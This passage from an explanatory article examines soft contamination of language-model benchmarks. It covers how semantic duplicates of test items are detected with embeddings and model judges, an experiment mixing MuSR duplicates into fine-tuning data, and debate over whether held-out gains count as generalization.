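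The difference between semantic duplicates and similar texts is largest on MuSR, but the closest texts to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a similar mystery, so that comparison doesn't test the effect of very close non-duplicates. MBPP had closer neighbours, but semantic duplicates beat them by only 4.8 points on the held-out half, with a standard error of about 5 if the two results are independent. Claude's worked answers could also account for part of the difference if the similar texts kept their original answers.

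The judged pairs are stronger evidence that an embedding score alone can't identify semantic duplicates. The share of duplicates was close to zero at low similarities and rose to between 60% and 85% above 0.8, so at least 15% of the pairs in that range were different problems. A high score can come from a shared topic, format or programming language, none of which is enough to solve the test item.

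Embeddings are still useful for narrowing the search. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize duplicates of MBPP tasks. In a test, it found 89% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs (0.7%). If 4 in every 10,000 texts were duplicates of a task, it would wrongly flag about 20 texts for every duplicate it found. About 40% of the texts with the highest cosine similarity were duplicates, so if it checked only those, its flags would rarely be wrong.

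Some developers now combine the two. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA models, describes a filter that uses embedding similarity to help shortlist possible matches, then uses a language model to classify them. The model flags copies, paraphrases, and leaked answers or methods, but not text that only shares a benchmark's style. The filter removed about 0.09% of the post-training examples, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. The much higher figures for MBPP and CodeForces come from different benchmarks and data, and from a broad definition of a duplicate.

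### How realistic was the dose?

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary training data. They estimated a natural rate from MBPP. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given task, and 0.40 × 0.001 is 4 in 10,000. They then took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the held-out mysteries was as follows:

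| Model | Ordinary data (%) | With semantic duplicates (%) | With exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised held-out accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models. (The abstract of an earlier version, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), gave 13 to 19 points, although its introduction gave 10 to 11.) The result for Olmo 3 is the least convincing. Duplicates had made no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

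The share of duplicates in the experiment may also be too high. At a rate of 4 in 10,000 for each of MBPP's 257 test tasks, up to 10% of the training data would duplicate some MBPP task, which seems implausible for a corpus made up mostly of web text. An appendix to the same paper mentions only tens to a hundred duplicates per task among about 350 million texts, though this may count only the matches the judges examined. The researchers found no natural duplicates for MuSR. The experiment shows that duplicates making up 5% of a fine-tuning set can raise held-out scores, but not that duplicates raised Olmo 3's published MuSR score.

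### Whether held-out gains count as generalization

On MuSR, training on the duplicates helped the models as much with held-out mysteries as with the duplicated ones. The held-out mysteries came from the same generator as the training examples but had no duplicates among them. The models apparently benefited from practice with this type of puzzle, whether or not they had seen a version of the question. Training on new mysteries built from unrelated trees of facts would test this directly.

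*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) classifies such practice as domain-level contamination, the text counterpart of training on other sketches. Under its definition, a model trained on a random half of a benchmark is contaminated for the other half, even though a random split is the standard way to measure generalization in machine learning. A gain on the held-out half shows that the model generalizes to new questions of the same kind, but it isn't evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind.

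*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) goes further and counts as contamination any semantically related information that is enough to point to the right answer. This would cover leaked solutions and discussions of a benchmark, but it could also cover an ordinary textbook chapter on the same method. Such a broad definition makes it hard to separate contamination from learning the subject.

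Rewording the test questions doesn't resolve the dispute. A model trained on semantic duplicates may do equally well with either wording, so a stable score doesn't rule out soft contamination. A lower score isn't conclusive either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a question but answer its paraphrase correctly, as well as the reverse. Some apparent signs of contamination may therefore be sensitivity to wording.

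Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the objection that developers may not need OOD generalization if they can include every common task in the training data. They accept that this could produce useful models, but argue that developers who do this should say openly that they have given up separating training data from test data. They add that even perfect interpolation between training examples may not be equivalent to OOD generalization in practice. They recommend that anyone using a benchmark to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar tasks also report a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.
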